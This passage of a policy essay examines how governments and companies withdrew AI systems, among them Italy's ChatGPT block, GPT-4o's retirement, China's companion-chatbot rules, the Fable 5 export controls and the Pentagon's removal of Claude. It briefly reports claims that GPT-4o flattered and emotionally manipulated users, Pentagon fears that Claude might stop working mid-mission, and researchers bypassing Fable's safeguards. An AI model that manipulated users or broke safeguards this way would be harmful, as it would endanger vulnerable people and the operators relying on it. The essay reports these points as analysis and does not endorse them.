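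| SyRI | Without being told | Other fraud investigations | Dropped after a court ruling |
| Robodebt | One letter at a time | Payslips and bank records | Dropped after four years |
| Horizon | One branch at a time | Nothing ready | Redress, but still in use |
| Police face recognition | In a few wrongful arrests | Ordinary detective work | Banned, then partly restored |

The reversal seems to have been fast mainly because the students were all harmed at once. They knew immediately that the fault was not theirs, whereas people with a Robodebt letter or a shortfall in the till often assumed that they had made a mistake. Many students also came from families that politicians are keen to please, while ministers had spent years describing benefit claimants as possible cheats. If the government had sent every Robodebt letter on the same day, it would probably have faced a crisis sooner, but perhaps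 would not have resolved it in four days.

Courts could make up for opponents' lack of numbers, but only if a case reached a ruling. SyRI's opponents challenged the legislation itself, so the government could not end the case by making an exception for one person. Robodebt's early challengers each disputed a single debt, so the department could let them win without ending the scheme. Inquiries had more mixed effects. The Ombudsman's inquiry prolonged Robodebt by two and a half years, while the later public inquiry exposed what officials had known and led to more money for the victims.

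For each of the three systems that governments dropped, the agency could do the work another way the next day, or leave it undone without stopping anyone's payments. The Post Office could do neither, and Horizon is still in use despite a court victory, a public inquiry and an act of Parliament. American police could always go back to working without face recognition, but they did not consider that good enough, and the few people wrongly jailed because of it had less influence than the police when crime became an election issue.

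Most AI systems that decide individual cases would harm people one at a time, as Robodebt did, but their victims would find the errors harder to prove. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show what was wrong with Robodebt's averaging, while a person whom a machine-learning model has scored as a fraud risk may have nothing to check.

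## What happened when chatbots were taken from consumers

Removing a chatbot is a more direct test of whether users can make a government back down than ending Robodebt was. Chatbot users chose their product, and some talk to it for hours a day, whereas the people Robodebt wrongly billed had good reason to want it gone. An Italian regulator forced a chatbot offline in 2023, and new Chinese rules led companies to remove several in 2026. For comparison, OpenAI twice removed a popular model on its own initiative, and users got it back the first time but not the second.

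### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI. *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024), a later decision, recounts the reasons. Some of ChatGPT's answers about people were false, and the service had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for people over 13. The authority also saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model.

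The order required OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data, and it took effect as soon as the company received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It did not forbid Italians to use ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. Some software developers complained online, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the block disproportionate. But the authority's members are unelected and did not need a minister's approval.

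OpenAI wrote to the authority on 3 April, and its managers met the authority's members by video two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object, and correct false information about them or delete it if correction was impossible. It could no longer use its contract with users to justify training on their data, and had to rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest" instead. Users in Italy also had to state their age before using ChatGPT. Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023) reported that the service was back on 28 April.

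These conditions were fairly easy to meet, because OpenAI could satisfy most of them by adding forms and notices to its website. A child could get past the age question by lying. The authority did not require a reliable age check immediately, but gave OpenAI until the end of May to produce a plan for one and until 30 September to begin work on it. None of the conditions required OpenAI to make the model more accurate.

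Still, the block worked as leverage, because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and knew what it had to do. It also led OpenAI to let all European users opt out of having their chats used for training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. A block would achieve less if the supplier didn't know how to fix the fault.

The authority's temporary order had changed the service within a month, but its later fine was overturned. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed to the Tribunale di Roma (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court annulled the decision on a point of jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

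### What the block cost Italian programmers

Italy had lost ChatGPT while its neighbours kept it, so the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could measure what the loss did to people's work. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere:

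$$\text{effect} = (\text{Italy}_{\text{after}} - \text{Italy}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

If activity fell by three points in Italy and by two points in the other countries, perhaps because Easter was coming, the estimated effect of the block is a one-point fall.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the block was still in force. They compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and concluded that Italian output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. But that figure covers only releases of finished versions of programs, and only by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of these users released something, and the block cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Their overall activity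 didn't change significantly, and neither did that of users without an affiliation.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study, replaced this one a year later and does not report the 50% fall. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before and after the block. Italian programmers as a whole produced about as much as before, but they were less likely to close an issue (GitHub's term for a reported bug or task). That likelihood fell by 0.45 percentage points against an average of 1.4%, or roughly a third.

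Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. Project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed, and this result holds up after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The evidence that they also did more work is weaker. These programmers may have done better because ChatGPT wrote poor code in early 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Today's models are far better at programming, so a block now would probably harm programmers more.

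Many Italians may have kept using ChatGPT during the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Google's index of searches for VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher in Italy than predicted from searches in other European countries. Over the week, it averaged 21 points above the prediction. Use of the harder-to-detect version of Tor, software that hides where a user is, rose by about 9%.

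The first paper attributes the fall in releases to the time programmers spent getting around the block. The second notes that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so some programmers probably went without the chatbot. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard as an alternative, but it was then open only to people in the United States and Britain.

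Losing ChatGPT did Italian programmers little measurable harm in the first week, the only one of the four that the study covers. The authority acted while dependence was low, so the study can't show what would happen to a firm that had spent three years building its work around the tool.

### GPT-4o came back once

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o was known for its warm, often flattering tone. In an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, many users said the new model was worse and asked for the old one back. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as "creative ideation" to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

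In the following months GPT-4o lost most of its remaining users. Subscribers had to select it because ChatGPT used GPT-5 by default, and free users couldn't select it at all. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT was passing some emotional conversations to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI called this a safety measure and continued it despite a petition. It also worked on the newer models' personality, which made them better substitutes.

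On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "the vast majority of usage has shifted to GPT‑5.2" and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected that the figure was low because OpenAI had made the model hard to choose.

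OpenAI's figure of 0.1% may understate GPT-4o's popularity, because only subscribers could choose the model. If the figure refers to all of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, at most about 900,000 people chose GPT-4o on a given day. They may have made up as much as 1.8% of the roughly 50 million subscribers, which is eighteen times OpenAI's figure but still a very small share.

The campaign that followed was small but persistent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going* (2026) that the main petition had 23,930 signatures in October, a year and a half after it began. A second petition, which asked OpenAI to publish the model's parameters for research, had 472. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco offices and brought hundreds of paper cranes. The campaigners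 first wanted the model back, then wanted OpenAI to let others run it, and by the summer some were asking only for a promise not to delete it, but OpenAI did not respond.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, the people who lost it included its most devoted users and many others who were annoyed that a familiar tool had vanished without warning. Nearly all of the annoyed users had moved on by February 2026. Those who remained probably cared more on average than the earlier protesters, but they were too few to worry a company of OpenAI's size. Restoring the model gave OpenAI six months in which most of the opposition disappeared.

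The company also removed the model in stages. Businesses and universities could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Software developers using the model through OpenAI's programming interface were unaffected at first. The customers with the most money and legal resources therefore had no immediate reason to join the protest.

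A government could phase out a consumer product in a similar way by ordering the supplier to make a safer model the default, close the old one to new users, and set the final date only when few users were left. This is easier for a company, which can watch usage fall every day and doesn't have to explain itself to voters. A gradual phase-out would also be a bad way to deal with an urgent danger. By November 2025, several families were suing OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users in long conversations. If those claims are right, phasing the model out over six months left the people most attached to it exposed for longest.

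### What China's rules required and what companies dropped

China's rules on AI companions are the only case here in which a government acted because of the attachment itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026, three months before they took effect. According to Article 2 in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), the rules cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating.

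Besides banning AI partners and relatives for minors, the rules forbid giving minors content that could encourage dangerous behaviour or provoke extreme emotions. Adults may still have an AI partner, but Sixth Tone reports that a service may not indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into decisions that harm them. If a user seems addicted, the service must send a reminder every two hours. Companies also may not design a service to replace users' social lives.

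Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that its companion feature would close on 15 July, and Alibaba announced on 4 July that Qwen would begin closing its own on 10 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. These features let people build a chatbot with a fixed character, and many of the chatbots they built were tutors or assistants, not companions.

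| | What the rules required | What Doubao and Qwen did |
|---|---|---|
| AI partners for minors | An end to the service | Closed it |
| AI partners for adults | Reminders, and no encouragement of dependence | Closed them too |
| Custom tutors and work assistants | Nothing, as education and work are exempt | Closed most or all of them |

The companies probably went further than the law required because they couldn't tell where its limits were. A service has to be pleasant enough that people return but not so pleasant that they depend on it, and a regulator could easily disagree with a company about whether its service was too pleasant. Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), argue in *Precise Regulation of Humanlike AI Interaction Services* that the rules need clearer definitions and should specify more exactly which companies have which duties.

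Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, so ByteDance had far more to lose from a dispute over its main app than from dropping one feature. It also directed users to Maoxiang, a separate app for AI characters, where it could keep its companion business. Other companion apps also stayed open, reported an influx of people from Doubao and Qwen, and began to check users' identities.

*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes the change sound more sudden and complete than it was. The companies gave six to twelve days' notice and closed features within apps that are still running. The "millions" are also uncertain. ByteDance counted more than 8 million custom characters on Doubao in May 2024, but that total includes tutors and assistants, and some people had made several characters.

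### How Chinese users have fared since

Qwen's users had six days' warning before they lost their old conversations and their characters' settings. ByteDance gave Doubao's users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, after which it would permanently delete the data. Doubao and Maoxiang run on separate servers, and users doubted that a transferred character would still be the one they knew, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

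The officials cited mental health as their reason. Zhang Linghan, a professor of AI law in Beijing, said that people who invest emotionally in such services can become dependent on them and lose the ability to resolve conflicts or form close relationships. There is little evidence yet on whether closing the features helped. It comes mostly from interviews, and journalists are more likely to find people who are upset than people who moved on without difficulty.

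A postgraduate student from Kunming told Sixth Tone that a chatbot based on a video game character, which she had talked to for more than five hours a day, had pulled her out of "the spiral of self-doubt". Another interviewee, a woman surnamed Chen, had modelled a chatbot on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted, and it made her cling to the past. Her experience is close to what the regulators feared, but losing the chatbot didn't cure her. She grieved, joined a group defending users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another chatbot version of her ex-boyfriend on a third platform.

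If many users did the same, the closures moved their dependence to smaller apps instead of ending it. Fudan University researcher Chen Yu wants platforms to give people time to mourn, save their memories and move their characters. That would be kinder, but letting people move their characters easily would also make it easier to stay dependent on them.

Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, shared the suspicion that the government's real aim was to raise the birth rate. She told the Associated Press that the authorities would ban any app that left women "too engaged to give birth in real life". No document or official statement has confirmed this, and concern about children's health is enough to explain the text of the rules. The suspicion is understandable because the government openly encourages people to have more children, but the rules leave AI partners legal for adults, and rules meant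 to increase births would probably restrict them for adults too.

### Why strong attachment made for weak opposition

Attachment gets people to join a campaign, which Olson's theory suggests is usually the hard part. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day has so much at stake that she will phone an official even if the call is unlikely to make a difference. This helps explain why GPT-4o's supporters were still campaigning eight months after they lost access to it.

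But attachment to a chatbot doesn't bring in allies. People who are happy with a newer model have no reason to join a user who wants GPT-4o. Saccharin was different because every dieter in America stood to lose the same thing at once. TikTok's users had a president who wanted credit for saving their app, whereas no prominent politician has seen much advantage in saving an AI companion.

Complaints about a lost companion chatbot can also strengthen the case for removing it. If a user says she can't cope without her chatbot, the regulator who banned it for causing dependence can quote her as evidence. Dieters' protests about saccharin, by contrast, had no bearing on whether it caused cancer. Attached chatbot users are therefore unusually easy to dismiss, even when the product was helping them.

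A democratic government that copied China's rules could expect users to grieve and rush to other apps as they did in China, because people react this way to losing the product, whatever the political system. If the rules were vague, it could also expect companies to remove more than the law required. OpenAI did something similar in Italy when it blocked the whole service in response to an order about personal data.

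China's experience is no guide to how many votes such a ban would lose, because no opposition party there could promise to bring the companions back. It is also hard to tell how angry people were, since censors may have removed some of the complaints. The Chinese government doesn't always ignore resistance, though. In January 2024 a regulator took down its draft limits on video game spending after the draft had wiped tens of billions of dollars off the value of Chinese games companies. Investors apparently had more influence on the government then than lonely users did in 2026.

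The largest difference may be in how suppliers behave. ByteDance fought the American law on TikTok to the Supreme Court, but in China it closed Doubao's companions on twelve days' notice, telling users the reason was "product function adjustments". A democratic government that tries to remove a popular chatbot will probably face a supplier that sues, lobbies and speaks on behalf of its users, which would be harder to overcome than opposition from users alone.

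## What happened when models were taken from firms and the US military

In 2026, the US government issued two orders against products made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One removed Claude from the Pentagon, and Anthropic went to court over it. The other cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched those models off for everyone and worked with the government to bring them back, which happened within three weeks. The two models went offline almost overnight, whereas the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude.

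### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans too

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending software against attack.

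On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter without a vote or a hearing, and can keep it confidential. This one became public only because Bloomberg printed it four days later.

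The licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including visitors to the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans in the United States could still lawfully use Fable. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for all customers, much as OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT for everyone in Italy.

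Lawyers quickly questioned whether the department had this power. The letter cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order applied to every foreigner and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

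It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user gets a reply but not the model's parameters. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress would let it control such access, which suggests that it couldn't already. The department's best answer may be that rivals can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the replies. But its rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

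Courts had little time to consider these objections. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. Courts rarely decide a new question that fast. A government can therefore suspend a product for a few weeks on doubtful authority if the supplier complies and the government lifts the order before a judge rules.

### The terms of Fable's return

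The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In exchange, the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

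Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. The company says the classifier stops the method Amazon found in over 99% of cases. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

It is hard to tell how much danger the suspension removed. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do what the Amazon report described. It also says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether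 his bureau had done that analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for it.

Most customers had another model to use. Padmanabhan (2026), in *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access*, reported that Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a firm that had moved its work to Fable on the first day could move it back on the fourth, though it went without the better model for nineteen days. Customers who reached Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait a little longer to get it back. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, was on general sale by 1 September.

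### Did anyone press for Fable's return?

The typical customer probably lost little from the suspension, because Fable had been available for only three days before the order and hardly anyone yet depended on it. Three days is enough time to try a model but rarely enough to build a product on it, retrain staff and give up the old way of working. Customers also had a good substitute and could switch to it with almost no effort or expense.

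Low dependence doesn't explain why the controls ended so soon. Legion's lawsuit shows that at least one customer objected, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* describes a letter of 18 June in which House members of both parties asked Lutnick for his legal reasons. But no public document or statement shows that customers or investors persuaded him to back down. The administration had said early on that it wanted Fable back, so a campaign against the controls would have been asking for what the government already intended to do. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release, both "as soon as possible".

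Amazon helped cause Fable's suspension, even though it was one of the companies best placed to defend the model. Amazon is Anthropic's leading cloud provider and sells access to its models, so it loses business when one goes offline. Amazon's researchers wrote the report that alarmed the government, and according to The Wall Street Journal, its chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the Journal's account.

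The order in which users regained access is the clearest sign that dependence influenced the decision. On 26 June, four days before the controls ended, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. These users could make the strongest case that they needed it, like the chlorine plants that got extra years to stop using asbestos. But they were also the least likely to misuse it, so Lutnick might have exempted them first even if none of them had asked.

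### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

The military had used Claude for much longer, since 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By early 2026 the Pentagon had $200 million contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but Claude was the only one of their models on its classified networks. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), this was because Claude was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was the largest contributor to the Pentagon's main cloud programme.

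This arrangement ended because of a dispute over limits Anthropic had set on the use of Claude. The company would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, feared that Claude might stop working mid-mission. The Pentagon was therefore acting on what the model might refuse to do, and did not accuse it of having harmed anyone.

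On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and gave it six months to hand its work over to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). That put the deadline at 27 August. Michael later recalled a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they might depend on one supplier with no alternative (Fortune, 2026).

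### What the courts could and couldn't stop

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, which led to two court cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief in the other case. In August, on the day the six months ran out, she struck down the blacklist permanently and called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

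The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to worry that a model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation.

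Neither lawsuit could have made the Pentagon keep using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's ruling left the military free to stop using the model and choose another supplier. It could have done so through ordinary procurement, without calling Anthropic a security risk, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The lawsuits mattered more for Anthropic's business elsewhere. Hegseth had first said that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Government lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

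This makes it legally easier for a government to stop using AI itself than to stop the public from using it, and the Pentagon's difficulties were almost all practical. An agency that stops buying a product needs much less justification than a regulator that bans one, because a ban interferes with other people's choices.

### Why it took seven months

Replacing Claude itself was quicker for the US military than changing everything people had built around it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure networks, called it "simple to swap out the models". But technicians also had to change how data reached the new model and check that it worked as the military expected, and the model needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon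 can take many months.

The largest job was replacing Claude in Maven, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Its makers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of its prompts and automated tasks. Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of Maven as well as connect another model, Reuters reported in an article carried by Air Force Times (2026). Meanwhile, Maven, with Claude inside it, was producing targeting information for the American campaign in Iran, Capital Brief reported. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to something else (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

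Staff resisted as well. Many thought Claude was the best model available, and some had used it to build their own AI agents for searching large amounts of data. One technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change. A chief information officer at another federal agency planned to delay, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Some contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or make sure they could return quickly to Claude.

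An order can fail if everyone expects it to end soon, because nobody wants to pay to stop using the banned models, and the unfinished work then becomes an argument for ending the ban. Hegseth had called his decision final, but the rest of the administration was less clear. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments from Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

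The ban caused much less trouble where Claude was one tool among several. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single company's language model (Fortune, 2026). Janes reported that the Marine Corps had said by 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven. These organisations faced the same order at the same time as the offices that needed until autumn to comply, which suggests that how deeply Claude was integrated mattered more than how long it had been in service.

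Finding a willing replacement was also quick. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. OpenAI later had to amend the deal, and its chief executive admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". But a replacement can be months away from doing the work even after its supplier signs a contract. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

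### When did Claude leave Maven?

Two weeks after the deadline, Michael said the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of September. He also said it had moved Maven "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

In early October the Pentagon said it no longer used Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC story that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). But the BBC's sources said Claude had stayed in Maven until the week before. The Korean news site iNews24, summarising the same story, says the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was in several of its systems.

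Both accounts of Maven could be partly true if Palantir moved the main functions early and some users kept running older tasks on Claude. Outsiders can't check, because the networks are classified. Michael had been responsible for the break with Anthropic, so he had good reason to say it was going well. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also had good reason to say so. He told CBS in October that Claude was gone and that the change had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that Sankar was speaking as one of the military's contractors.

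If the BBC's sources are right, the Pentagon finished about a month late, a small overrun for such a large job. Before the order, some people familiar with the systems had told Defense One that replacing what Claude did could take a year or longer. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence software company, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. These estimates may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have hurried the approvals because its leaders cared so much about the outcome.

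### How the two cases compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | 3 days | More than a year |
| Depth of integration | Slight for most customers | Classified networks, Maven, tools built by staff |
| Substitute | Anthropic's older models, ready at once | Rival models that needed approval and testing |
| Time from order to last use | Almost overnight | About seven months |
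| Overrun | None, as there was no phase-out | About a month past the deadline |
| What happened next | The models returned after 19 days | Rival models took over the work |

Removal took longer where people had built more around the model and the substitute was less ready, which fits the view that technical dependence slows a withdrawal. But who controlled the models could also explain much of the difference in timing. Anthropic could turn off Fable on its own servers without asking its customers. The Pentagon had to remove Claude itself, one system at a time, and chose to keep using it until it had a replacement. It could have stopped much sooner if it had accepted a sudden loss of capacity.

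The phase-out was acceptable because nobody thought Claude was doing damage in the meantime. The Pentagon called it a risk to national security while relying on it in a war, so its leaders evidently did not consider the danger immediate. A government that found a targeting system misidentifying civilians could hardly leave it running for seven months while engineers prepared a replacement. It might have to choose between letting the harm continue and working without the system.

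### Removing a supplier and removing a capability

The Pentagon removed an AI supplier, but its staff kept using AI for the same tasks. Ending the use of AI for those tasks would have meant giving the work back to people or not doing it, which is much harder than removing a supplier.

The formula for a user's loss shows the difference. Suppose that in a year an intelligence office gets work worth 10 from Claude, 9 from a rival model and 3 from analysts with spreadsheets, and that either change costs 4 in the first year. Changing supplier costs the office

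$$L = 10 - 9 + 4 = 5$$

in the first year and only 1 in each later year. Giving up AI costs it

$$L = 10 - 3 + 4 = 11$$

in the first year and 7 in every year after that. An office that changes supplier mainly has to get through the move, and its staff may even come to prefer the new model. An office that gives up AI has a lasting reason to want it back.

Reuters found a little evidence of what the second kind of change would be like. One official said that after the order, staff who had used Claude to search large sets of data were sometimes doing it by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, which the official thought wasteful. But the gap was temporary and affected only some offices, and nobody has published figures on how much slower or less accurate the work became.

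While the Pentagon was giving up Claude, it was encouraging its staff to use more AI. One official told DefenseScoop, which published Vincent's report, that subordinates could not bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Michael reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. If he is right, the department may have depended more on AI overall by the end of the year, even though it relied less on Anthropic.

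Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whoever made it, and should keep several. Having several would help if there were another contract dispute or if one supplier fell behind. But rival models can share a dangerous fault, and if the Pentagon had to withdraw them all, its staff would have to search the data by hand again.

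## How strong are the political defenders of AI?

When the US government cut off Fable 5, no large group of customers demanded it back, and Pentagon staff who preferred Claude could do little more than work slowly. Voters had no say in either decision. In Pierson's account of retrenchment, voters matter because they can punish politicians who take something away. To do that, they have to know what they would lose and organise around it. AI suppliers know what they would lose, and some of their owners spent heavily before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 to show that they could punish politicians.

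### Who paid for the campaigns

The largest campaign group is Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. The override could make a harmful deployment harder to reverse, because any state legislature can currently ban a product in its own state, whereas under national rules suppliers would mainly have to persuade federal lawmakers.

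Leading the Future (2026) reported in its official filing for January to March 2026 that it began the year with $39.3 million, took in $25.2 million, spent $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left. NOTUS (2026) reported the committee's claim that its wider network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Outsiders can't check that total because it includes nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors.

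The super PAC has very few publicly named donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million it had raised by the end of March. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who co-founded a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Olson's problem of members leaving the work to others hardly arises in a group this small.

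The main rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and much of its backing comes from Anthropic. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports that the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. AI companies are therefore funding both sides of the argument, much as large and small refiners disagreed over lead. A supplier may back strict rules because it thinks they are right, because they would cost its rivals more, or both.

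Lobbying may do more than campaign spending to protect a product, since regulators and committee staff usually settle the details of a withdrawal. In one quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, the chipmaker Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Meta's figure covers all its lobbying, only part of which concerns AI.

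### What the money bought

The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second. The industry's spending against him may have contributed to his loss, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

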